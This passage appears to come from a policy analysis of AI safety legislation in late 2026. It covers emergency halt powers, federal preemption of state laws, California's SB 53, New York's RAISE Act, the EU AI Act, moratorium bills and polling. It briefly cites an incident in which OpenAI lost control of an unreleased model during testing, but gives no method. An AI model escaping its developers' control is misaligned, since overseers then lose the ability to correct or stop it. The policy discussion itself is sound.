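Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, because losing control of a model counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. The secretary would have had more trouble suspending the model, since the damage was small and he would have needed to show that something far worse was imminent. He also couldn't have used the bill to make OpenAI hand over documents, because it gives the regulator no subpoena power.

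Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would do worse on the same test. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Although Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, both limits exclude the attack, which began during a test of an unreleased model. He wants Congress to pass the bill before January, and a short amendment could close both gaps.

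Under either bill, the power would belong to an official whom the president can fire at will. The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. That would protect companies from improvised orders like the one in June, but if Lutnick chose to do nothing, no other federal agency could restrict a model on those grounds.

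### The fight over state laws

Preemption is probably the hardest issue to settle. Federal law could set a ceiling, which would stop states from demanding more, or a floor, which would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force.

The June draft would have barred states from setting stricter AI rules than the federal ones for three years. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act let states keep general laws, protections for children and rules for organisations that use AI. It narrowed the restriction to safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting, but these are the core of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.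 If a court later struck down the federal disclosure rules as a violation of free speech, the bill would not automatically restore the state rules it had displaced.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the ceiling into a floor. This should win over many Democrats, including Lieu, who says he would reject a ceiling. But it also removes preemption, the main thing Republicans got from the original trade. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, so he has little reason to support a bill without it. The new version could pass the House on Democratic votes alone, but it would then need support from four Republican senators and from the president, whose March framework calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

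A compromise might preempt state laws only where a federal duty at least as strong is already in force. Companies would avoid duplicate reports, and states would keep their laws until the federal system worked. Legislators would still have to decide who judges whether a state law is stronger than the federal duty.

Trump has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had settled this by the end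 of November, but lawsuits can have an effect before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

### What already binds developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not give any official the power to stop a model.

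Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, to pay for annual audits, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 left out the shutdown and release rules from the start, and before the final vote legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. Wiener joins the House of Representatives in January.

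New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after negotiating changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

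Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three that requires independent audits. Companies will choose and pay their auditors, and the law sets only vague standards for auditors, so Bullock expects companies to seek out lenient ones, as he warned they would under Anthropic's draft. He also doesn't think Illinois has the capacity to run a complex technical programme for companies based elsewhere, which is partly why he wants a federal regulator.

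States have passed disclosure rules and, in one case, an audit requirement. The governors of California and New York blocked or removed the provisions that could have stopped a dangerous model. Both are Democrats whose party controls the state legislature, so a Democratic majority in Congress wouldn't guarantee a stronger law.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher.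 For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation in California.

This is the strongest legal power over frontier models in any Western jurisdiction, but the Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on sale. The Commission could keep an American model off the European market, but the company could still use it in California to build the next one.

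### Prospects for a ban or a moratorium

The Sanders–Casar bill will almost certainly expire on 3 January without a vote. If its sponsors reintroduce it, they will have allies. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, co-sponsored it in the House, and Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, has published a plan to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, a new House member also from Michigan, has called for a pause on AI development.

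That is still far short of 60 senators. Many Democrats who want to regulate AI prefer testing and audits, including Mark Warner of Virginia, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee. The bill would need votes from nearly all of these Democrats and at least four Republicans, plus Trump's signature. Its broad list of banned abilities makes this harder, because opponents can say with some justification that it would outlaw products their constituents use.

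A narrower bill has better prospects. Crowell & Moring reports that Khanna plans one that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards was in place. It would have a clear aim and a condition for ending, and it overlaps with Trahan's plan to make companies disclose and audit work on self-improvement. Congress might realistically start with disclosure in 2027 and add limits if the reports were alarming. But Khanna's bill would stop some of the companies' most valuable research, so they would probably fight it much harder than they would fight a reporting rule.

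Sanders and his allies could still gain from a losing vote, because a recorded vote would show which legislators support a halt, and campaigners could use the record in 2028.

### What voters have told pollsters

Polls show wide support for slower and safer AI development, but the result depends on the question.

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Across several versions of the question, 58–61% said yes. That spring, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a differently worded question about a pause, and 51% were in favour and 25% against.

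The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit AI that surpasses people, surveyed 2,000 American adults about such AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should either never build it or not build it until it was proven safe and controllable. Only people who chose "never" clearly support the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. When asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Most (72%) also wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

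These surveys predate the Hugging Face attack, so opinion may have hardened since. In a later AP-NORC poll, from September 2026, most Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that question measured worry rather than support for any remedy. Still, it is fairly clear that rules and testing have overwhelming support, while a pause has a smaller majority that shrinks under some question wordings.

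### Why support hasn't settled the votes

Pollsters rarely mention what a policy would cost or ask whether people would change their vote over it. The November exit poll included a question about votes, but the question combined AI and data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These measures may slow the growth of compute in some places, but voters could have supported them solely because of electricity bills and noise.

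People who agree that AI needs rules disagree about which ones. When the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws by 99 to 1 in 2025, much of the opposition came from groups worried about child safety. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had accepted a compromise on the ban while she believed it protected state laws on children and artists, and the compromise failed when she changed her mind. Transformer guessed that a ban limited to state laws on extreme risks would have passed. Politics has changed a lot since then, but a safety bill may still do better if it wins these groups' support.

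Gun control shows how little broad public support can achieve in the Senate. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, about 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A proposal to extend the checks to more sales got 54 votes in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress did pass a narrower gun law in 2022, a month after another school massacre, with 65 votes in the Senate.

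The comparison suggests that a disaster may help most when a modest bill is ready. AI regulation has some advantages over gun control, because the parties haven't yet taken fixed positions and several AI companies say they want a law. But a future AI disaster could be much worse than the ones so far, and waiting for it would defeat the purpose of regulating.

### Where each demand stands

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

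| Demand | Legal status | Main obstacle | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Approved for the defence bill, with final votes to come | Late lobbying by Nvidia or the White House | Congress passes the bill and Trump signs it |
| Disclosure and incident reports | Binding in California and the EU, and in New York from January | The parties disagree about preemption | A deal on state laws that Trump will sign |
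| Independent audits | Required by Illinois's new law, promised under the White House Accord, and proposed in the FRONTIER Act | Preemption, and Trump's preference for voluntary rules | Companies miss their Accord dates, or sponsors attach audits to next year's defence bill |
| Waiting period | Voluntary at Anthropic, with no law | The leading House bill doesn't include one | Trahan or a senator adds it to a bill on recursive self-improvement |
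| Power to halt a dangerous model | The EU can remove a model from its market, and the FRONTIER Act would let Washington stop its development | Trump's opposition, and disagreement over how much danger to require | A serious incident, or a court ruling against orders like the one in June |
| Moratorium on frontier development | Proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill, with no vote | Too few Democrats, almost no Republicans, and a likely veto | A disaster, a new president in 2029 or a credible agreement with China |
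| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Proposed in the same bill | The same votes, and a definition that may cover current models | A much narrower definition with Republican sponsors |
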